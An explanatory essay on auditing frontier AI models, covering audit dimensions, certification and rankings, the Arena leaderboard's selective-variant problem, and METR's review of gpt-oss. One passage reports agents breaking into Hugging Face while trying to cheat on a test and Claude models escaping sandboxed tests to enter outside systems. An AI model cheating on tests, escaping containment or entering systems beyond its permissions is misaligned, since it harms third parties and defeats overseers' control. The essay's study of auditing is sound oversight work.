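# Auditing frontier AI models: capability, behaviour and governance

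## What a frontier AI audit examines

A frontier AI audit is an independent examination of a leading general-purpose AI model and the company behind it. The auditor checks the company's claims about safety and security, compares its practice with stated criteria, and reports conclusions with the reasons for them. As in financial auditing, much of the evidence is confidential, so the public depends on an outsider who has seen it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information". They count a model as "frontier" if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests, so a model can lose that status without changing when better ones appear.

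### Model, system and company

A model is a set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what text or code the model produces for a given input. A file of weights does nothing on its own. A system is the model plus everything used to run and restrict it: its standing instructions, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or a command line), and the filters that block certain requests and answers. The company trains the model, builds systems around it, decides who may use each system, and protects the weights from theft. Most frontier companies run many models and many more systems at the same time.

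A model that can find security flaws in software is useful both to people who fix those flaws and to people who exploit them.

Some harm comes from the model's weights. The model may judge a dangerous program to be safe, or write a working exploit for someone who asks. Other harm depends on the system built around the model. In a plain chat window the model can only describe a flaw, but with a command line and a network connection the same weights can exploit it. Strong controls can also keep a worrying model fairly safe. A company can do damage even when the model and the product have no faults, for instance by storing the weights carelessly. A thief who copies them gets the model's capabilities without the product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

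Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test the public version of the flaw-finding model, find it well controlled, and never hear of a research version with wider permissions that staff use every day. The finding would be correct, but readers would still get the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues think such errors are common enough that auditors should study the whole company. They base this more on reasoning than on a record of failed audits, since audits of the kind they propose hardly existed when they wrote.

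Events later in 2026 did support one part of it, that a model can cause harm without being released to the public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts two cases. In the first, agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In the second, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have had no outside connection, and had entered other organisations' real systems. Neither case began with a customer using a product, so an audit limited to released products would have missed both. All three levels played a part, because the models had the skill, the systems around them had tools and some route out, and the companies had chosen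 to run the tests under those conditions.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and "assurance" interchangeably, even when they want different things. For example, someone who calls for an audit may want proof that a company follows a rule, or evidence for a lawsuit.

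An evaluation is a single test or measurement. A tester might give the flaw-finding model 200 programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the company claims that ordinary accounts cannot obtain working break-in code, the verifier opens an ordinary account, tries to get some, and reads the logs. An audit uses evaluations and verification as evidence, judges that evidence against stated criteria, and explains the judgement. If the model found 140 of the 200 flaws, for example, an audit could judge whether the company followed its own safety policy when it released the model with that result.

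Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates a measurement from the conclusion drawn from it. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence each can give, on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

### Three questions about one model

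According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what AI systems can do, some look for problematic behaviour, and some assess a company's safety protocols. A full audit covers all three dimensions: capability, behaviour and governance.

Capability is what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to draw it out. In the running example, they test whether the model can find a flaw in real-world software without being told about it, and turn that flaw into a working attack. One well-documented success is strong evidence that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions.

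Behaviour, or propensity, is what a model tends to do, and how often, under given conditions. For example, an audit might test whether a model asked to check one program also probes other machines on the network, and whether it reports what it did. A single good run proves very little, so the audit has to report how often the model behaves this way and under what conditions. That rate may not hold under other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

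The governance dimension covers the company's rules, decisions, records, security and safeguards. Auditors ask whether the company knew about the flaw-finding skill before it let staff or customers use the model, who approved that use, and on what evidence. They also check whether the filters, monitors and access limits work as the company claims.

Safeguards are a borderline case. An auditor can attack a software filter much as they would attack a model. But the auditor is checking a promise by the company, and the company can loosen the filter in an afternoon without changing the model's weights, so safeguards fit better with its other decisions. Computing hardware is also hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a separate object of study, alongside models, systems and governance, because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running a large training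 job or an internal system that the auditor does not know about. Records of who used which chips for what are company records, however, so they fit within the governance dimension.

An audit needs to cover capability, behaviour and governance mainly because the findings on one can't be inferred from the findings on another. A model may be very good at finding flaws and behave well in every test, while the company keeps its weights on a poorly protected server. A less capable model may exceed its permitted limits in one run out of fifty. The remedies differ too. As NPR explains, a developer that discovers a dangerous skill may make the system decline certain tasks for the general public, while a developer that discovers lying or unassigned actions may disclose them or postpone the release. A reassuring result in one area usually depends on an assumption about another. For example, if a model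 can attack real software but refuses to, the refusal offers some reassurance only while the company keeps the weights away from people who would train the model to stop refusing.

### From internal audits to three layers

AI auditing is a young field. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces it to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. Much of the early work examined finished products from outside. In one well-known case, auditors found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

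In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) saw two weaknesses in this approach. Outside auditors usually arrived after the product had already harmed people, and they could see only its outputs, because companies kept training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. The paper proposed an internal audit, in which a dedicated team of employees would examine a product during development and before launch. The procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The team first settles what the product is for and whom it might hurt. It then maps who built what and lists the ways the product could fail, collects the design documents and data descriptions (or writes the missing ones), and tests the product where the risks look worst. Finally, it considers the results, which could lead to a decision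 to abandon the product.

The obvious difficulty with internal audits is that the auditors work for the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that lawmakers had come to rely too heavily on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. It cited Google, which had dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved central to its plans. The paper also set out the conventional classes of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner examines it or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, a supposedly independent body examines it, though a firm that the company selects and pays may be a third party in name only.

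They based their remedy on a survey of audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other industries, mostly in the United States. They compared the systems on five points: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what special access and legal protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the report. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, whereas outside auditors of AI mostly had none.

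Together, the two papers describe a trade-off between how much an auditor can see as an insider and how freely they can speak as an outsider. Frontier audits in 2026 are meant to combine both advantages by letting outsiders see almost as much as insiders do.

Mökander and colleagues addressed a different problem, the generality of large language models. Earlier audits checked whether a tool for one purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, met the norms of its sector. A large language model doesn't belong to a single sector and can end up in thousands of products that its maker has never seen. They therefore proposed audits in three layers, illustrated here with the flaw-finding model.

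| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | For the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The company that builds the model: its procedures, its lines of responsibility, its record of how development went | Staff, internal documents, training data | Has the company decided who may use the model, and written down why? |
| Model audit | The model after initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product | The model's parameters and training data, but not the company's internal processes | How well does it find flaws, and how does it react to unexpected requests? |
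| Application audit | A product built on the model, before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | Does a bank's code-checking tool use the model as its maker intended, and what happens to the bank's customers? |

The layers inform one another. A model audit lists the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product's designers took account of them. Records from products in use go back to the company, which can revise the model, and the governance auditor checks that the company has a way to receive this feedback. Mökander and colleagues argue that the audits give real assurance only when someone coordinates them in this way. They leave open who should coordinate the audits and who should conduct them.

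The three dimensions of a frontier audit divide the work differently from these layers, although the two schemes are similar and both use the word "governance". The layers differ in what is audited (a company, a model or a product), while the dimensions differ in the question asked, and two of the questions concern the same model. The 2023 model audit puts capability and behaviour together. Its four suggested characteristics are performance, robustness to odd inputs, resistance to leaking training data, and truthfulness. Performance concerns what the model can do, while truthfulness largely concerns what it tends to do. None of the four covers what a model does when it can run commands on somebody's machine. Mökander and colleagues offered the list only as examples, so an auditor could add to it, but the audit would still not separate capability from behaviour.

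A frontier audit examines the developer and mostly leaves out the applications built on its models, so someone else has to audit the bank's code-checking tool. Brundage and colleagues defend this focus because improvements made by the developer reach every product built on the model, but they accept that risky uses still need their own checks. The drawback is that a company could pass a frontier audit in every dimension while a product built on its model treats people unlawfully.

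Governance also means something somewhat different in a frontier audit. In the 2023 scheme it is chiefly a review of process, but a frontier audit also tests the safeguards by attacking them and covers the developer's internal use of the model. The 2023 scheme covered internal use only in part, by asking governance auditors to look at the precautions around high-risk projects that companies would rather not discuss in public.

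### Who does the work in late 2026

Non-profit evaluators, government institutes and commercial firms all take part in audits, mostly by agreement with the companies rather than because a law requires it. Among the non-profits, METR tests frontier models and investigates incidents, SecureBio concentrates on biology, and Transluce studies how models behave and how well others test them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce and the research organisations Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems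 that developers then fixed. The consulting firm Accenture works inside Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Brundage and colleagues found that up to December 2025 outside assessors tested mainly capability and, increasingly, behaviour, and gave comparatively little attention to how companies govern themselves. The newer arrangements partly address this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators' tasks include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess monitoring at OpenAI as well as the alignment of its models, meaning whether they act as their developers intend.

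## How an audit differs from a certificate and a ranking

A frontier audit produces a report that gives reasons for its conclusions, but many people want something shorter. A bank choosing a supplier would like a certificate, and a newspaper would like a ranking of companies. Certificates and rankings are useful, but they serve different purposes from an audit.

| | Audit | Certificate | Ranking |
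|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the company's claims true, and do its practices meet the stated criteria? | Does this product, organisation or person meet a fixed standard? | Which model or company scores higher? |
| Criteria | Chosen for the audit: the company's own policy, the law, good practice | The requirements of a published standard | A common score, with weights that the ranker chooses |
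| Form of the result | Conclusions with reasons and reservations | Yes or no, within a stated scope | An ordered list |
| How long it stays valid | Until something important changes in the model, its safeguards or the company | Usually a fixed term, provided later checks find no serious fault | Until the next update |
| Who relies on it | Boards, regulators, insurers, and others who can weigh the reasons | Customers, purchasing departments, public authorities | The press, the public, buyers drawing up a shortlist |

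An auditor of the flaw-finding model might report that the company's filters stop most customers from obtaining break-in code, but that staff use an unfiltered version and nobody keeps proper records of that use. A certificate would leave this finding out, and a ranking would only include it as part of a number.

### How certification works

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means checking that something meets specified requirements. For example, a committee writes a standard for fire doors, which might require a door to hold back flames for thirty minutes. A certification body applies to an accreditation body, which checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The certifier then gathers evidence about a manufacturer's doors. NIST, the US standards institute, lists testing, inspection and audit as ways to do this. A laboratory might burn a sample door, an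 inspector might look over doors as they leave the factory, and an auditor might go through the factory's quality records.

Before the certifier issues a certificate, someone who took no part in gathering the evidence reviews it and decides whether the door meets the standard. If it does, the certifier issues a formal statement, known as an attestation. The International Organization for Standardization's draft guidelines for certification schemes (ISO, 2025) follow the same order and add a final stage, surveillance, in which the certifier tests more doors or visits the factory again. If quality has slipped, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

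In a certification scheme, "audit" means only supplying evidence for someone else's decision, whereas a frontier auditor also draws the conclusions and has to defend them.

### Products, management systems and claims

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The requirements for the product itself, whether a fire door or an AI model, have to come from another document. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17065*, from a US accreditation body, attributes a certificate's value to the trust that an impartial and competent third party creates by showing that the product meets its requirements. Before anyone could certify the flaw-finding model, someone would have to write a standard that specifies which attacks to try and which results are acceptable.

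ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. Under these rules, a certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles issues such as data quality and risk. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, published by the British standards body BSI (2025), describes AI management system certification as a new market, so customers have little history by which to judge how strict the certifiers are.

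ISO/IEC 17029 applies to bodies that verify or validate claims. Verification checks claims about what has already happened, such as a company's statement that it tested the model on 200 programs before release. Validation checks whether claims about the future are plausible, such as a forecast that a new filter will stop 99 percent of attempts to obtain code for breaking into computers. This work resembles a frontier auditor's more closely than the other two, but the verifier checks the claim as the company worded it. If the company claims only that it ran the tests, the verifier can confirm the claim even if the results were alarming.

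A management-system certificate leaves out most of what a customer might want to know about a particular model. The certifier checks that the company assesses risks and corrects faults, but doesn't try to get working exploits out of the model or count how often it exceeds its permissions. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of misbehaviour and largely lets the company decide how much risk to accept, so a company can follow an orderly procedure and still make a reckless decision. The certificate may cover a cloud service but not the research group, and the company may release several new models before it expires. Organisations that build no models can get the same kind of certificate. According to IEC (2025), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, the scheme is for organisations that "provide, develop or use" AI systems.

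A certificate has some value for an audit. A certifier may make an important finding, such as that nobody recorded who approved a release, and the frontier auditor can start from the certifier's file when examining governance.

### Rankings and their weights

When a ranking combines several scores, someone has to decide how much each one counts. If company A scores 90 for testing its models and 60 for governance, while company B scores 70 and 75, that decision determines which company ranks higher.

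| Weight on testing / governance | Company A | Company B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 75 | 72.5 | A |
| 30 / 70 | 69 | 73.5 | B |

Neither company changed anything between the two rows. A comes first if testing carries more than three sevenths (about 43 percent) of the weight, and B comes first if it carries less. More testing can't establish the right weight, because that depends on which failures the reader worries about. Averaging also lets a high score make up for a low one. If the minimum acceptable score in each area were 65, A would fall short but still rank first under equal weights.

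The latest edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which the US non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, ranks nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, with 37 indicators in total. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged them across reviewers and then across domains, so all six domains count equally. Anthropic came first with 2.66, or a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

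Within a domain, each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most. This uses their expertise, but the institute acknowledges that it can make the grading less consistent. Readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Some of the ranking depends on very small differences. Z.ai took fifth place with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Their letter grades are identical in five domains, and in governance Alibaba Cloud has the better grade, a D- against an F. The printed letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, so the order must come from the decimal scores behind them. A little more weight on governance could well reverse it. Anthropic's first place looks much safer because it leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI could overtake it only if risk assessment, where OpenAI leads, counted for far more than the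 rest.

The evidence is a bigger problem than the weighting. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute says it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It also could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Missing information is also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition for which it didn't return the survey. Returning the survey is one of the indicators, so part of the fall may reflect reduced disclosure, though the institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

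eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the scores as certifications of how safely individual models perform. The index is better suited to comparing what companies disclose and promise, which a confidential audit of one company can't do. The reviewers also graded against absolute standards, so readers can see that the leading company earned only a C+. A plain list from first to ninth would have hidden that.

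### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The ranking has a lot of influence. For example, the Future of Life Institute used it to help choose which companies to include in its index.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from contests between pairs. Each model *i* receives a strength β*ᵢ*, and the estimated chance that model A beats model B is

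P(A beats B) = e^β_A / (e^β_A + e^β_B).

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them into scores. Two models can be compared without meeting directly, because their results against shared opponents place both on the same scale. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

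Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices broke this assumption. A few large companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Every measured score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. If β̂*ₖ* is the measured strength of variant *k*, the expected value of the largest of β̂₁ … β̂*ₙ* is greater than that of any one of them, provided there are at least two variants and the measurements vary.

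The size of the effect is less certain. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers' experiment on the live site is better evidence. They submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. That 17-point gap is well within the margin of error, so a company that may discard the lower-scoring copy can pass four rivals without improving its model. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

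Companies whose models appear on the site can also collect visitors' prompts and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had together received less than a third. To test how much the data helped, they trained versions of one model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also describes the risk that models become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

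Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the site and had complained that one of them appeared in too few comparisons. They disclose this, but it is still a reason for some caution about their claims of unfair treatment. It matters less for the test with identical copies, because those scores came from the site's own visitors.

The Llama 4 case involved a more basic mistake about which model had earned the score. In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, and a model with that name reached second place on the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself because Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*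 (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The comparisons they published showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

The organisers later added the released version. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. A single social media post is weak evidence for the exact position, but Meta's own wording confirms there were two versions.

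The score may have been accurate for the model the voters saw, but people wrongly applied it to a different one. An auditor could easily make the same mistake after testing a version the company had prepared for the audit.

### The dispute over pass-or-fail results

People disagree about whether an audit should end in a pass or fail. One argument for a verdict is that a hospital with no AI specialists can act on "pass" but may not know what to do with sixty pages of findings. Pass-or-fail results also make companies easier to compare, provided every auditor asks the same questions.

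Liability is a less obvious reason to keep audit questions narrow. In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, one commenter argued that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. This makes sense for auditors, because if they find that a company had a written release policy on a certain date, they can produce the policy in court. A finding that the risks were acceptably low is much harder to defend, and an auditor worried about liability might hedge it so heavily that it becomes meaningless.

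The main objection is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for frontier audits that are detailed enough to use. The companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. An auditor who announced a pass today would often have to invent the threshold or accept one the company had chosen.

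Even with an agreed threshold, results close to it can be uncertain. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) explains that a laboratory giving a pass-or-fail result must use a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. Suppose a standard let the flaw-finding model exceed its permissions in at most 2 percent of runs, and the auditor saw it do so once in 100 runs. The measured rate is below the limit, but a confidence interval would show that the true rate could easily be above it.

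A pass can also give false reassurance, because people repeat the word and forget the scope. Companies that know the pass mark also have a reason to aim at it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a general risk for audit standards and call it Goodhart's law, by which people optimise for a measure once it becomes a target. The effect can be large, as in the ArenaHard experiment, where the win rate doubled while other skills hardly changed. Making the standard vague would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will shop around for a favourable opinion if standards are too flexible.

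NTIA allows audits against a standard, but accepts that auditors may have to weigh several factors where no consensus standard exists. In both cases, it says, they must disclose the scope and method. Its list of audit questions includes some that are largely factual and some that require weighing. One is whether a system's controls and performance are as the company claims, which an auditor can often answer with a yes or no. Another is whether the company has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree". Answering only yes to that would hide the most important judgement in the audit, which is how much reduction is enough.

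On this evidence, it is better for auditors to give yes-or-no answers to narrow factual questions and reasoned conclusions on broad ones. The liability argument is a good reason to define the factual questions carefully, but not to drop the broad ones, which the public most needs an auditor to answer. Financial auditors already have standard forms of opinion between approval and rejection.

### When an audit could feed a certificate

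An audit can properly be used as evidence for a certificate when a published standard already specifies what the model or company must achieve, in enough detail that two competent auditors would normally reach the same answer. The certificate must also state what it covers, and an accredited body must decide whether to issue it, separately from the people who did the audit.

Product certification offers a possible pattern. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* describes schemes that combine initial testing of the product with an assessment of the supplier's quality management system, followed by surveillance. ISO says certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes under ISO/IEC 17065. A scheme for the flaw-finding model could therefore combine an audit of the company's management system with attacks on a named version of the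 model and its filters, and then monitor both. Most of the procedure already exists, but the detailed requirements for the model are missing.

Certifiers would have to check AI models much more often than fire doors, because a company could loosen a filter the day after a yearly visit. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate pending a review. They admit that experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger one. If the threshold is too low, certifiers will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a certificate may stay in force after the model has changed too much for it to apply.

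Some audits should not lead to a certificate even when every test went well. If a company refuses an auditor access to its internal systems, the auditor can still publish a useful report that explains the refusal and limits the conclusions. A certifier who issued a simple pass on the same evidence would hide the refusal from customers who rely on the certificate.

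## Turning safety claims into audit questions

AI companies make safety claims in model cards (published reports on a model's tests and risks), policies, and statements to customers and regulators. Many of these claims are too vague to check. If a company says it tested a model "thoroughly", no evidence could prove it wrong, because the company decides what counts as thorough. An auditor therefore collects the claims and rewrites them as questions that evidence could answer either way.

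### From a claim to a question

Suppose a company says the safeguards on its model for finding software flaws prevent misuse. The auditor needs to know which safeguards the company means, which product they protect, and what sort of attacker they are meant to stop. A narrower claim might be that a skilled person with an ordinary account can't obtain a working exploit from the model within two days. A single case of someone doing so would disprove it. The original claim also covers stolen accounts and staff with special permissions, so the auditor has to split it into several questions, and the company may be right about only some of them.

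Each question needs a criterion, the standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. The auditor then lists the evidence that would settle the question and decides what error would matter.

| Company's claim | Audit question | Criterion | Evidence needed | Error that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards prevent misuse" | Can a skilled tester with an ordinary account get working break-in code within two days? | The company's own policy | Attempted attacks, filter logs | One working exploit |
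| "We welcome outside testing" | Did qualified evaluators get access free of charge? | A legal code | Contracts, invoices, access logs | A fee, or a refusal without good reason |
| "We control internal use" | Does everyone who can use the unfiltered version have a recorded approval? | Good practice in information security | Permission lists, approval records | One unapproved user |

The choice of criterion can decide the result, because a company is less likely to violate its own policy if the policy promises little. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing AI regulations, which generally require a company to have a safety policy but may not specify much of what it contains. Some legal criteria are specific but cover only procedure. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), under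 the EU's code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access. An auditor can easily check this, but a company could comply and still have a dangerous model. Good practice may be a stricter criterion, but an auditor who uses it has to show that competent people agree on it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw on all these sources and to write down their questions, measures and conditions for success before they see any results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that a filter stops 94 percent of attacks could then decide that 90 percent was enough. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Auditors can do both if they keep the original questions and report the later ones separately.

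Financial auditors call an error material if it could change a decision by someone who relies on the report. An unapproved user of the unfiltered model is material, but a misspelt name in an approval record probably isn't. Materiality also affects how much testing the auditor needs. If every attack has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a success rate of 1 percent would be material, an auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success at that rate needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 attempts. For a rate of 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent and the formula is only a starting point.

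An auditor who only collects a company's claims will miss the subjects the company avoids. Brundage and colleagues therefore list four categories of risk for an audit to consider: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They found that company policies cover information security fully but social risks only in part, and that the new Californian and New York laws omit social risks. If a company makes no claim about one of the categories, the auditor can ask why.

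### Three functions of outside assessment

The auditor can check the company's own work or run new tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on practice among its member AI developers, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation starts from the developer's own evidence. Assessors can rerun the developer's tests, which sometimes exposes scoring mistakes or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. In a methodology review, they examine the design of the tests without rerunning them, for example by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that this kind of review can't catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the tests. In a holistic review, assessors look for gaps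 in the argument from the results to the safety conclusion, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. Agreement between different methods is usually more convincing than a successful rerun of the original test, because a faithful rerun repeats any flaw in the test's design.

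Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff, as when outside biologists design tests for a company that employs few biologists. It can greatly improve the developer's work, but it is not a check on that work. If the same biologists later audited the company, they would be reviewing their own tests.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of capability, with robustness assessments added for models closer to it. This saves scarce experts for the riskier models. But the developer's own tests normally determine how far away a model seems, so a developer with weak tests could qualify for the lighter check.

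### METR's review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A company can't recall such a model, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) claims that even after determined retraining, the model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats.

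The evidence came from an experiment by OpenAI's own researchers, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). They acted as a skilled attacker with a large computing budget, possibly millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to search the web and answer specialised biology questions, and another on 264 hacking exercises. For comparison they used o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by a single point. The hacking version completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

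OpenAI's claim depends on several narrower ones:

- A realistic attacker could not retrain the model much better than OpenAI did.
- The tests measure the skills that an attacker would need.
- OpenAI ran and scored the tests correctly.
- The results fall below the line for High.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, was one of three outside reviewers and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the retraining data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the researchers had retrained in the same way, rather than from gpt-oss. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

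OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations on drawing out dangerous capabilities more fully or adding tests. The recommendations had to bear on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's staff had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not examine what might happen if a group with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

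METR reviewed the methodology without rerunning any tests. It looked for weaknesses in the design and focused on ProtocolQA, a biology test that asks a model to find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. The earlier model o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA was what kept a model below High, a fault in that test, or too little training of the model for it, could change the verdict. METR's focus on the evidence most likely to alter the decision is an example of materiality.

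It made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and marked six as urgent. They included checking ProtocolQA for faults, training the model on similar material, and separating failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of skill. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss with several changes. It had o3 insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. Gpt-oss stayed below the expert baseline even with the extra training, which made the result more credible.

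The count of adopted recommendations is less clear. METR reports that OpenAI adopted nine of its 17, but its own table adds up to eight. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 12 of them urgent, and acted on 11. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, which marked six as urgent, then only five came from anyone else, and at most 11 could be urgent, not 12. OpenAI must have grouped or graded some recommendations differently. Even a claim like "we adopted the reviewers' advice" therefore needs a definition before anyone can check it, although this discrepancy doesn't affect the safety of the model.

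In its sixth and most important urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, explain them, or describe how it had registered them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed.

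METR therefore could not conclude that gpt-oss was below High, because it had no threshold to compare the scores with. Even the published baseline is unclear. OpenAI calls the 54 percent mark on ProtocolQA the "consensus expert baseline", while Wallace and colleagues define it as the 80th percentile of expert accuracy. These are different measures, so an auditor would have to find out which one OpenAI used.

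METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR made one material edit, at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison of the criteria for High in the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR disclosed the edit and says its conclusions did not change, but readers can't see a piece of evidence about the unresolved point.

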